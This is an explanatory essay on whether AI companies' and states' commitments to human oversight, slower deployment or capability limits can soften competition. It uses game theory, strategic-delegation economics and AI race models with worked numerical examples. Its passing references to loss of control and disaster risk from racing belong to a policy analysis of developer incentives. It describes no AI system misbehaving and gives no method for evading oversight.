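# Whether commitments to human oversight or restraint can soften AI competition

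## The question and the terms

AI companies, and the states behind them, compete to build more capable systems. Most of them also say they want to be careful, which takes time and money. A commitment to human oversight or restraint is one attempt to reconcile these aims. A company or state binds itself, in a way others can see and rely on, to keep people in charge of what its AI does, release systems more slowly, or leave some capability unbuilt. Rivals may respond by competing less hard, or they may take the business, and economists, game theorists and AI policy researchers disagree about which to expect.

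Some companies sell AI agents, which are programs that pay invoices, change software or answer customers with little supervision. Such a company can require a person to approve every consequential action, such as any payment above $1,000, but it then has to pay the approvers, and its customers have to wait for them. A rival's similar agent without the approval step is cheaper and finishes sooner. Whether the first company gains or loses by committing to human approval depends on how the rival, the customers and the government respond.

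### What a company can promise, and who pays

Human oversight means that people review or approve what an AI system does, or are able to stop it. The company has to pay the reviewers, and customers wait longer. Both burdens recur with every action, so they grow with the business. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count this kind of burden as a performance cost; their example is a speed limit on self-driving cars.

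A company that deploys more slowly loses time in which it could lock in customers who would find it a nuisance to switch, and get hold of scarce hardware, data and researchers before others do. Investors bear most of that loss, and people who would have used the product go without it for a while. The loss may be small, though. Askell and colleagues also cite research in which latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the front-runner's spending and face fewer surprises from regulators. And a company can delay a sale while its researchers carry on at full speed, so slower deployment need not mean slower development.

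A limit on capability is the most drastic of the three because the company gives up a product altogether, as when it refuses to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties. Shareholders lose the revenue, and would-be users never get the tool. A state that accepts such a limit may lose military capability. Outsiders will also find the limit harder to check than an approval screen or a launch date.

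A company might make such promises in the hope that its rivals will hold back too, so that it doesn't fall behind. It may also hope that customers will pay more, good staff will join and stay, and regulators will be more lenient. Askell and colleagues argue that most industries come to make safe products because of similar incentives from buyers, lawsuits and rules. They doubt that these incentives work as well for AI, because buyers can seldom judge how safe a system is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Finally, a company may hope that its promise will lead to rules that bind everyone. Microsoft, for instance, called for regulation of facial recognition that would make every company invest in safeguards. Drug companies also want to be first to market, and Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they don't keep cutting safety to get there is that regulation,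 liability and the market hold them to a minimum standard.

A commitment to oversight can still make the market less safe if it drives customers to a less careful rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies split a market evenly. The careful company's agents make 2 serious errors in every 10,000 actions and the rival's make 4, so the market average is 3. The careful company then adds human approval, which halves its error rate to 1, but the extra cost drives customers away until it has only a fifth of the market. The market average rises to 3.4, even though the commitment worked as intended inside the company that made it and neither company became more careless.

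The rival may gain the technical lead as well as the customers, and with that lead, more influence over how the next systems turn out. The rival's caution also depends on what other companies do. When one company cuts safety work to go faster, it lowers the others' expected position in the race, which gives them a reason to cut too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same concern about governments, whose officials might come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

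### Binding oneself

In everyday speech a commitment is any serious statement of intent. The sense that matters here is narrower: a step that removes or penalises a party's own later options, so that others can predict what it will do. The idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book that first came out in 1960. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". (In a later note, Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled that he hit on this in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself.)

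His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this and can hold out for nearly that much. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying even $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the seller accepts it, and the buyer gets a better price because he made one of his own options worse.

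This works only if the seller can see the bet and the buyer can't get out of it. Schelling pointed out that the seller might offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer, which would put the buyer and seller back where they began.

By this standard, a company makes a commitment if it writes human approval of its agents' actions into contracts and customers can sue over a breach. If it announces the approval step but can drop it next quarter without penalty, it has only made an announcement. The line between the two isn't sharp. Schelling allowed that a loud declaration may be enough on its own if backing down would ruin the speaker's reputation and everyone would notice. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, treats public statements as a fairly weak commitment device and adds that a device has to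 match the stakes. The paper argues that no realistic promise outweighs a state's belief that its survival is in question. A promise covering "payments above $1,000" also leaves a company much less room to reinterpret it later than one covering "consequential actions." A promise is credible when rivals have reason to expect that the company will keep it even when doing so goes against its interests.

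Schelling's point does not carry over directly to AI. His buyer bound himself to be tough. In another of his examples, a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver, seeing this, has to give way. A company that promises restraint does the reverse by binding itself to slow down. That makes it predictable, but its rival may want a competitor that predictably slows down.

Whether restraint softens competition therefore depends on the rival's best reply. Economists call choices strategic complements if a rival's best reply to one party doing less is to do less too, and strategic substitutes if its best reply is to do more. Either could happen in AI. A company that tests its models for longer takes some pressure off a rival, which can then test for longer too. But the delay also leaves customers unserved for a few months, and the rival might hurry to win them. The same distinction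 applies to strategic delegation, in which owners give a manager a goal other than profit because of how rivals will respond to it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Most of the argument about AI races uses two games from game theory. In each, two parties, A and B, choose at the same time whether to hold back or to race. The tables list A's payoff first and B's second. Which game it is depends only on how each party's payoffs rank, though their size can affect how much trust it takes for both to hold back.

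In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma to set out a view they later reject. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as able as the most competent people in every kind of mental work.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

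The stag hunt, also called the assurance game or trust dilemma, is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best by copying B. If both hold back, neither has a reason to change. The same is true if both race, so distrust alone can keep them stuck in the bad outcome. Askell and colleagues give the general rule that a party should hold back if its expected payoff from doing so, given the chance *p* that the other will too, is higher than its expected payoff from racing. With these numbers, that means 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* above one half. If mutual restraint is worth 6 instead of 3, any chance above 20% is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, because even a party certain of its rival's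 restraint gains by racing.

The kind of promise matters as much as the game. A unilateral commitment holds whatever rivals do. It can work in the stag hunt, because once B is sure that A will hold back, B gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, it lets B get 4 by not holding back. A conditional commitment holds only if, or only as long as, named rivals do the same, and it can work in both games. If A binds itself to do whatever B does, B must choose between 3 and 2 even in the prisoner's dilemma, so B holds back. But A has to be able to see what B is doing and respond before B has won, which is difficult when A must observe a training run inside another company. Schelling drew much the same contrast with two games, one in which only a pair of promises helps and one in which a single party's promise is enough.

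Which game does AI competition resemble? A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, has a simple model in which the answer depends on the risk of disaster. A party that builds superintelligence alone wins an amount *W* if the system does what its makers intend, and loses *D* if it does not, which happens with probability *p*. If both parties pause, both get zero. Pausing is then the better reply to a rival's pause whenever *pD* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or

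*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma until the risk of disaster passes 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad, the race becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 10%. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both estimated the risk at 10% or higher.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more pessimistic result for the research organisation RAND. In their model, countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first outweighs the risks they perceive. When the risks outweigh the benefit, cooperation is more stable, but countries may still accelerate. Much of the difference arises because the RAND model assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AGI and lets them choose only how fast to go, whereas the LessWrong model lets both stop.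 If somebody will build AGI regardless, the RAND model is closer to the truth.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a position in between. They argue that a race is far more dangerous than its supporters admit, and set the payoff for racing together at 1. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, so they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly, racing still never does worse than holding back with those numbers. Their table is on the border between the two games, and slightly lower payoffs for racing would make it a stag hunt.

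Some races start out as neither. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careless players earn 2 each per round and two careful ones earn 1 each, so in any single round both do better if both are careless. But careless players run a growing risk of losing everything as the race goes on. Over the whole race, two careful players expect 59 each, while two careless ones expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Mutual carelessness is therefore worse once the risk passes about 13%.

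The three kinds of restraint may not belong to the same game. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match 604 multi-party AI risks to six standard games, and the average risk fitted three of them. The paper links races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. This would suggest that human approval spreads more easily than limits on capability, though that may be too optimistic for everyday agents. The LessWrong model is a stag hunt because a disaster also harms the builder. When an unsupervised agent pays the wrong invoice, the customer loses the money, and the company that sold the agent may hardly be affected unless a court makes it pay.

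### What the evidence can show

Economic theory and models of AI races work out what would follow from assumed payoffs. They can identify the conditions under which a promise works, but not whether those conditions hold. Experiments in which people play such games can reveal behaviour that the models leave out, although playing for a small sum differs from running a company. Researchers also have language models play these games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models played more extremely than people in the race game with the growing risk of loss. This makes them doubtful stand-ins for human executives.

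The conduct of AI companies is more direct evidence on the question, but it is harder to interpret. If one developer publishes a safety policy in spring and a competitor does so in autumn, the competitor may have followed the first developer's example, or both may have been worried about the same regulator. Only the first case is reciprocation, which means that a rival holds back because another party did. The same doubt applies to the September 2026 pledges to slow down and admit outside evaluators.

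Market and survey data help show whether customers and staff reward restraint, though people don't always buy what they tell pollsters they want. Law determines who can enforce a promise and the penalties for breaking one. Arms control offers decades of cases with stakes closer to those between the United States and China, but weapons are an imperfect guide to AI. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on research finding that treaties work best when inspectors can easily tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one and when neither the armed forces nor the economy relies on it widely. General-purpose AI does badly on both counts. The paper argues that a project to build superintelligence might do better because it would need data centres too large to hide.

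## Commitment in ordinary markets: when holding back changes a rival's behaviour

An old argument in economics implies that restraint is unlikely to last. A company that spends money on anything but profit earns less than its rivals and grows more slowly, until it fails or its owners stop the spending. Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953, in a passage that Blume and Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. Friedman wrote that a company may act out of habit or by chance, but it will prosper if its actions happen to match those of an informed profit maximiser. If they don't, it will lose resources and survive only while outsiders fund it.

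Alchian had made a weaker claim three years earlier in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). To survive, a company needs some profit, not the maximum possible, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors. So an AI developer with the best model could pay human reviewers out of the model's earnings and still be in business ten years later, though probably not if a rival with an equally good model did without reviewers.

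Alchian also imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If someone then moves the stations to another road, a different group gets through, although nobody has changed course. Similarly, a new liability rule could affect which AI developers survive without changing any developer's mind.

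Blume and Easley checked the argument formally. If companies can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, and their owners are equally patient, a profit maximiser drives out a rival with persistently lower returns. A more patient owner reinvests more, which can make up for a lower return. The argument is much weaker once the model includes outside investors. Investors who are mistaken about which companies are profitable can keep unprofitable ones going indefinitely, and may even grow richer themselves. For AI developers that depend on investors' money, investors' beliefs about safety may therefore matter more than this year's earnings.

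### A goal that rivals respond to

In Blume and Easley's model, every company takes market prices as given, so none has a reason to care what its rivals are trying to achieve. In a market with two or three large companies, rivals' goals do matter, and a company that openly pursues something other than profit can earn more profit than one that pursues only profit. John Vickers published this result, the main one in the theory of strategic delegation, in 1985, and Sklivas reached similar conclusions in 1987.

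Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, set it out in two stages. First, each owner, who cares only about profit, writes a contract for a manager. Then the managers, who know each other's contracts, compete. ("Owner" can also mean a board or a chief executive, and "manager" whoever makes the day-to-day decisions.) The contract rewards the manager for

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

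At α = 1, the manager maximises profit. At α = 0.8, the manager treats a unit that costs 10 as costing 8, and so sells more. Above 1, the manager treats costs as higher than they are and sells less. Fershtman and Judd found that owners choose an α below 1 when companies compete by setting quantities, and above 1 when companies sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices.

To see why, suppose that company A can bind itself to a slightly higher quantity, or a slightly higher price, before company B responds. The change in A's profit is

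direct effect + (effect of B's choice on A's profit) × (B's response to A).

The direct effect of a small change is zero because A was already making its best choice given what B was doing, so only the product on the right matters. When firms compete on quantity, both factors in that product are negative, because more output from B lowers the price A gets, and B produces less when A produces more. Their product is positive, so A gains by producing more. When firms compete on price, both factors are positive, because a higher price at B sends customers to A, and B charges more when A does. A therefore gains by charging more. The best commitment is aggressive when firms compete on quantity and soft when they compete on price.

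Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer gave a more general test in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983). The test is whether more aggressive play by one company raises or lowers its rival's gain from being slightly more aggressive too. If it raises the gain, the choices are strategic complements, and if it lowers the gain, they are strategic substitutes. Prices are usually complements and quantities are usually substitutes, but there are exceptions. For example, quantities can be complements when a 1% rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage. So we can't conclude that AI companies' choices are strategic complements just because they post prices.

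*The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a teaching page, explains the nicknames that Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole gave the possible strategies in 1984. A "fat cat" commits to being soft so that its rivals will be soft too, and a "top dog" commits to being tough so that they back down. If being soft would only make rivals tougher, a company should keep a "lean and hungry look" and not commit to being soft. An AI developer that promises restraint in the hope of calming a race is attempting the fat cat strategy.

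### The same promise in two markets

Suppose that A and B have no costs, each decides how much to sell, and the price is 120 minus their total output. A earns *q*A × (120 − *q*A − *q*B), which is highest when

*q*A = (120 − *q*B) / 2.

B follows the same rule, so each sells 40 at a price of 40 and earns 1600. Now A binds itself to act as if each unit cost 6, although it still costs nothing. Its rule becomes *q*A = (114 − *q*B) / 2, while B's stays the same. Together, the two rules give 36 units for A, 42 for B and a price of 42. A's profit falls to 36 × 42 = 1512 and B's rises to 42 × 42 = 1764. A sells 4 fewer units and B sells 2 more, so B captures half of the sales A gave up and also gets a higher price.

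A would have done better with the opposite promise. If it acts as if each unit brought in a bonus of 6, it sells 44, B cuts back to 38, and A earns 1672. But B can make that promise too. When each company chooses its best bonus given the other's, both choose 24, sell 48 each and earn only 1152 each. If only one company has that bonus, it earns 1792 and its rival earns 1024, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. Fershtman and Judd also show that these distortions shrink as the number of companies grows. In this market, the best bonus is 24 with two or three companies and about 11 with ten.

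Now let the companies set prices. Each one's sales are 120 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price, again with no costs. A's best price is

*p*A = (120 + *p*B) / 4,

and B's rule is the same, so each charges 40, sells 80 and earns 3200. If A acts as if each unit cost 6, its rule becomes *p*A = (132 + *p*B) / 4. A then charges 43.2 and B follows part of the way, to 40.8. A sells 74.4 units and earns about 3214, while B sells 81.6 and earns about 3329.

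A's gain depends entirely on B's response. If B had kept its price at 40, A would have charged 43 and earned 3182, less than it started with. The gain is also less than half a percent, and it becomes a loss if A acts as if each unit cost more than about 11. B gains roughly nine times as much as A without promising anything. But if B makes the same promise, each earns 3344, so in this example firms can adopt the promise out of self-interest.

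Both companies end up charging customers more. Sklivas describes price-setting companies with such managers as closer to collusion than they otherwise would be. This softens competition without making either company more careful.

### When holding back costs real money

So far the manager has included the 6 in calculations without A actually paying it, but human reviewers have to be paid. If review actually costs A 6 per unit, prices and sales in the second market are the same as before, but A keeps only 43.2 − 6 = 37.2 on each of its 74.4 units. Its profit drops to about 2768, while B still earns 3329. The table shows the profits for each combination, with A's first.

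| Prices, review costs 6 per unit | B reviews | B does not review |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | 2888, 2888 | 2768, 3329 |
| A does not review | 3329, 2768 | 3200, 3200 |

Each company earns more by not reviewing, whatever its rival does. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the companies wouldn't want to switch to reviewing together, because both earn more when neither reviews. Review would benefit customers and bystanders, but nothing in the table makes the companies take them into account.

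Customers might pay for review, however. Suppose it raises A's base demand, the 120 in its sales formula. How far must it rise for A to earn 3200 again? At its best price, A sells two units for every 1 of margin, so its profit is 2 × margin². That equals 3200 when the margin is 40, which means a price of 46 and sales of 80. B responds to a price of 46 by charging (120 + 46) / 4 = 41.5. Base demand must then satisfy

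80 = base demand − 2 × 46 + 41.5,

which gives 130.5.

A loses two sales for each 1 it adds to its price, so the extra 10.5 is what A would get if customers were willing to pay 5.25 more per unit. Customers therefore have to cover 5.25 of the 6 that review costs. B's higher price in effect covers the other 0.75, so the strategic effect pays for only an eighth of the review. If B had kept its price at 40, customers would have had to cover all 6.

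Even that eighth disappears if A's new customers come from B. *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1999) points out that the rule about substitutes and complements assumes that a commitment doesn't directly change how the rival responds. A safety promise that takes customers from the rival does change it. If every unit added to A's base demand comes off B's, A's base demand has to reach 134 instead of 130.5, and B cuts its price to 38 to keep its remaining customers.

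In this market, B's decision to start reviewing doesn't depend on whether A reviews. B gains from review when its own base demand would rise by more than 10.5 (or by more than 14 if the new customers come from A), and these thresholds are the same whether or not A reviews. Both companies might well adopt review one after the other, but each would be responding to its customers, which isn't reciprocation by the definition used here.

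The market may still become safer. In the earlier invented example, human approval made the market less safe because the careful company kept only a fifth of the customers. Here the careful company keeps almost 48%, even if customers place no value on review. With the same error rates as in that example, the market's average error rate falls from 3 to about 2.6 per 10,000 actions.

### Promises that rivals can't see or don't believe

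Everything above assumes that B knows what A has bound itself to do. Fershtman and Judd defend this assumption by arguing that companies seldom change managers' contracts, that rivals would learn the real incentives over time, and that each owner wants rivals to know them. None of this is certain for a promise inside an AI company, where outsiders may see the published policy but not the bonuses or deadlines.

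Michael Katz found in 1991 that contracts generally don't work as commitments when rivals can't see them. If B can't see A's contract, B has no reason to charge more than 40, and A's promise to act as if each unit cost 6 just reduces A's profit to 3182. A profit-seeking owner therefore wouldn't write such a contract, and B knows that. Frictions between owner and manager, such as a manager's dislike of risk, can still give a hidden contract some force as a commitment.

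Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that even a very small chance that B misreads A's commitment can destroy the commitment's value. In the quantity market, A would most like to commit to selling 60, to which B's best reply is 30. Suppose B expects A to sell 60. If B then receives a report that A is selling 45, it will assume the report is wrong and still sell 30. But A's best output against 30 is 45, so A would cut back to 45, and B should not have expected 60. The only stable outcome is the ordinary one, in which each sells 40.

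This result is fragile. It assumes that the companies don't randomise. If they can, there is also an equilibrium close to the one with full commitment, as long as errors are rare. The result also concerns an action that A can change without B noticing, which is less likely when A has signed contracts with hundreds of customers who would complain about the change.

Even a visible promise may also not last. Suppose A announces its contract, B raises its price to 40.8, and A's owner then privately tells the manager to go back to maximising profit. A charges 40.2 and earns about 3232, which is 18 more than if it had kept its word. If B expects this, it won't raise its price in the first place. Schelling's house buyer had the same weakness, since the seller could pay the third person to release him from the bet. Even without cheating, owners might not choose the original contract. Fanti, Gori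 and Sodini (2017) found in *Managerial Delegation Theory Revisited* that the standard results may fail when owners have to bargain with managers over their pay.

### Social responsibility as a commitment

Economists have used the same reasoning to ask whether social responsibility can be profitable. In *Socially responsible firms and endogenous choice of strategic incentives*, Kopel and Brand (2012) model two companies that each choose how much to produce. One maximises profit, while the other maximises profit plus a share of consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay. Both can hire managers. If their costs are similar, the socially concerned company has the larger market share and the higher profit, though its profit starts to fall once it gives consumer surplus too much weight.

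The quantity market above shows the same pattern even without managers. As A gives more weight to consumer surplus, its profit rises from 1600 to a peak of 1800 at a weight of one third, then falls back to 1600 at a weight of 0.6. A earns more because its concern for consumers makes it sell more, which leads B to sell less. An AI developer that wanted to give as many people as possible cheap access would fit this model. One that slowed its sales for safety would lose profit, because its rival would respond by selling more.

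Manasakis, Mitrokostas and Petrakis (2012), in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility Activities and Corporate Governance in Imperfectly Competitive Markets*, look at socially responsible qualities that buyers can't check. If owners hire a chief executive who personally cares about social responsibility, buyers have more reason to believe the company will deliver those qualities. AI safety has a similar problem, because a customer can see an approval button but not how carefully anyone reads the request. The commitment is weaker if the chief executive can easily be replaced.

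Costs may also depend on how many companies join in. In *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility*, companies commit to a mission that can include goals besides profit and then compete. A summary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) gives the example of clean energy, where a company that adopts the technology alone has high production costs, but costs fall for everyone if several do. Human review might likewise get cheaper if companies shared software for reviewers or agreed on standards. In the price market above, though, cheaper review wouldn't be enough to make joining worthwhile for B. Even if B's joining made review free for both companies, B would earn 3200 by joining and 3329 by staying out. Joint adoption would also have to bring in customers or reduce the companies' costs below what they were before either introduced review.

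### Prices and capacity in AI

Some parts of the AI business look like the price market. A developer that sells access to a model posts a price, can change it overnight, and competes with models that are similar but not identical. As long as it has spare computing capacity, it can serve new customers. Human review also fits this market, because it adds a cost to each action. A rival that sees the careful company raise its prices has some room to raise its own, which makes the promise of human review less expensive than it looks.

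Competition over chips, data centres and electricity is more like quantity competition. Developers order them long before they use them, and when chips are scarce, any that one developer passes up go to another. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that companies which first build capacity and then compete on price can reach the same outcome as if they had competed on quantity. So AI developers may in effect be competing on quantity even though they post prices. If one developer promises to build less or to train smaller models, its rival may build more.

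The rival also has to be able to respond. Fershtman and Judd note that competitors cannot influence a manager's output if a contract forces the manager to produce a fixed amount. Similarly, if a developer has already signed contracts for years of data-centre construction, a competitor's restraint may not change its plans in either direction until those contracts run out.

Most large developers compete in both ways at once, and a promise about one market can affect the other. The central point of *Multimarket Oligopoly* is that a company's actions in one market can change its costs in a second, and so change how its competitors behave there. A developer that keeps an agent off the market for six months frees the chips that would have run it. If the developer uses those chips to train its next model, its rivals face a stronger competitor in development, even though customers see it holding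 back.

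## Models in which AI developers choose speed and safety once

In an ordinary market, a company that holds back loses some sales, and its mistakes mainly harm its own customers and bystanders. In models of AI races, by contrast, developers compete for a prize for finishing first, so a company that is slightly slower may get none of it. A disaster could also harm every developer, including the careful ones.

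Each developer wants to move fast enough to win the prize but slowly enough to avoid a disaster. A self-interested developer ignores the harm that a disaster would do to its rivals and the public, so it doesn't slow down enough. If it does hold back, its rivals have better odds of winning and face a lower risk of disaster. In most of these models, each developer chooses only once, which leaves out repeated play and hidden progress.

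### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that several later papers build on. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

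A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range up to μ, so a higher μ makes skill matter more compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a small gain when μ is 10 and a large one when μ is 0.5.

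Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. On the other hand, its AI is now more likely to fail by ε, which matters only if it wins. The gain and the loss balance when

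*se*/μ = 1/*n*, or *s* = μ/(*en*),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to 20%. With only two teams there is no risk, even at full enmity. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

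Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know their own capability and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these results at full enmity:

| What teams know | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

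A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and two teams that know they are equally capable skimp on safety to get ahead of each other. The 0.5% is an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger, because when each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

The teams in this model can't make binding commitments, but we can use it to work out what would happen if one could. Suppose two teams both know that one leads by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. Without commitments, the leader wins, but only by keeping its safety level down to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, since at any higher level the laggard would lower its own safety enough to overtake it. The risk of disaster is then 75%, and the expected payoffs are 0.25 for the leader and 0.05 for the laggard.

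If the laggard binds itself to full precautions, the leader takes full precautions too, because it can do so and still win. The risk disappears, and the leader gets a payoff of 1 and the laggard 0.2. If the leader binds itself instead, the laggard overtakes it by choosing a safety level just below 0.8. The risk still falls, to about 20%, but the leader's expected payoff is only 0.16, while the laggard's is 0.8.

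### More firms, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but they still race.

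In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well join and hope to win.

An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Each firm chooses a speed *x*, and *X* is the total speed of all firms. A firm wins with probability *x*/*X*. A disaster happens with probability 0.1*X* and costs every firm 1. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1. Each firm therefore expects

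(1 − 0.1*X*) × *x*/*X* − 0.1*X* = *x*/*X* − 0.1*x* − 0.1*X*.

Extra speed raises the firm's chance of winning at a rate of (*X* − *x*)/*X*². It also lowers the firm's expected payoff by 0.2 per unit, half because a disaster might wipe out the firm's prize and half because the disaster would also harm the firm directly. The firm speeds up until the gain equals the loss. With two firms, each chooses a speed of 1.25, the risk of disaster is 25%, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.125.

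With three firms, each slows to 1.11, but their total speed rises from 2.5 to 3.33. The risk rises to 33%, and each firm expects to lose 0.11. But none wants to quit. If one stopped while the others kept going at 1.11, it would have no chance of the prize and would still face a 22% risk of disaster, so it would expect to lose 0.22.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources may make the race safer because each firm can do more safety work alongside its work on capabilities. This is a reason not to assume that limiting computing power is safe in every market. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

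### What one firm's restraint does to the other

According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that if one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. They give up safety partly to keep pace with that company, so they have less reason to do so when it slows down. The company that commits can sometimes gain as well.

In the two-firm example, suppose A commits to a speed of 0.8. B speeds up until 0.8/*X*² = 0.2, so total speed *X* is 2 and B's speed is 1.2.

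| | A's speed | B's speed | Risk of disaster | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | 1.25 | 1.25 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| A commits to 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 20% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Both commit to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 16% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

B slows down because it is now the likely winner, so extra speed improves its chances less than before and is no longer worth the extra risk. A loses only 0.005, B gains 0.155, and everyone outside the race faces less risk. But B slows by only 0.05, while A slows by 0.45, so A's restraint accounts for nine tenths of the fall in risk.

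B's best speed is highest when the firms are level. B would also slow to 1.2 if A sped up to 1.8, because it would then have less chance of catching A. When the firms are nearly level, B hardly responds if A speeds up or slows down slightly. As a result, the best speed for A to commit to here is the 1.25 it would have chosen anyway, so it can't gain from committing.

As in the price market, A would be tempted to break its promise. Once B has settled on 1.2, A could go back to about 1.25 and expect 0.14 instead of 0.12.

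### Favourites and underdogs

Real rivals are rarely evenly matched. In a two-party contest of this kind, the party more likely to win slows down when its rival does, because its lead is now safer. The party more likely to lose speeds up when its rival slows down, because it now has a better chance of catching up.

Avinash Dixit showed in 1987 that the favourite in a contest gains by committing to try harder, while the underdog gains by committing to try less hard. Kyung Hwan Baik and Jason Shogren added in 1992 that, if the contestants can choose when to move, the underdog goes first and the favourite waits. Both then make less effort than if they had moved at the same time.

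Their contests don't include a disaster that harms every contestant, but the same pattern appears in the invented example. Suppose each unit of speed costs B an extra 0.1, perhaps because it pays more for chips, which makes it the weaker firm.

| | A's speed (stronger) | B's speed (weaker) | Risk of disaster | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | 1.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.28 | 0.04 |
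| B commits to 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 12.5% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| A commits to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 16% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| A commits to 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 | 33% | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The weaker firm gains from restraint, since it gives up a race it would probably have lost and faces a much lower risk of disaster. The stronger firm loses by slowing down, because the weaker one speeds up slightly. The stronger firm's most profitable commitment is to go so fast that the weaker firm gives up, which raises the risk to 33%. A leading AI developer that promises restraint therefore sacrifices more than a second-place developer would, and it can't count on its rival to slow down too.

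This assumes that the weaker party can tolerate losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard has little chance of success, the laggard waits unless it catches up. But a more hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of success deploys now despite the risk. It would be more careful if it caught up, because it could then get the same performance more safely. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster, so restraint by the leader could be dangerous against such a rival.

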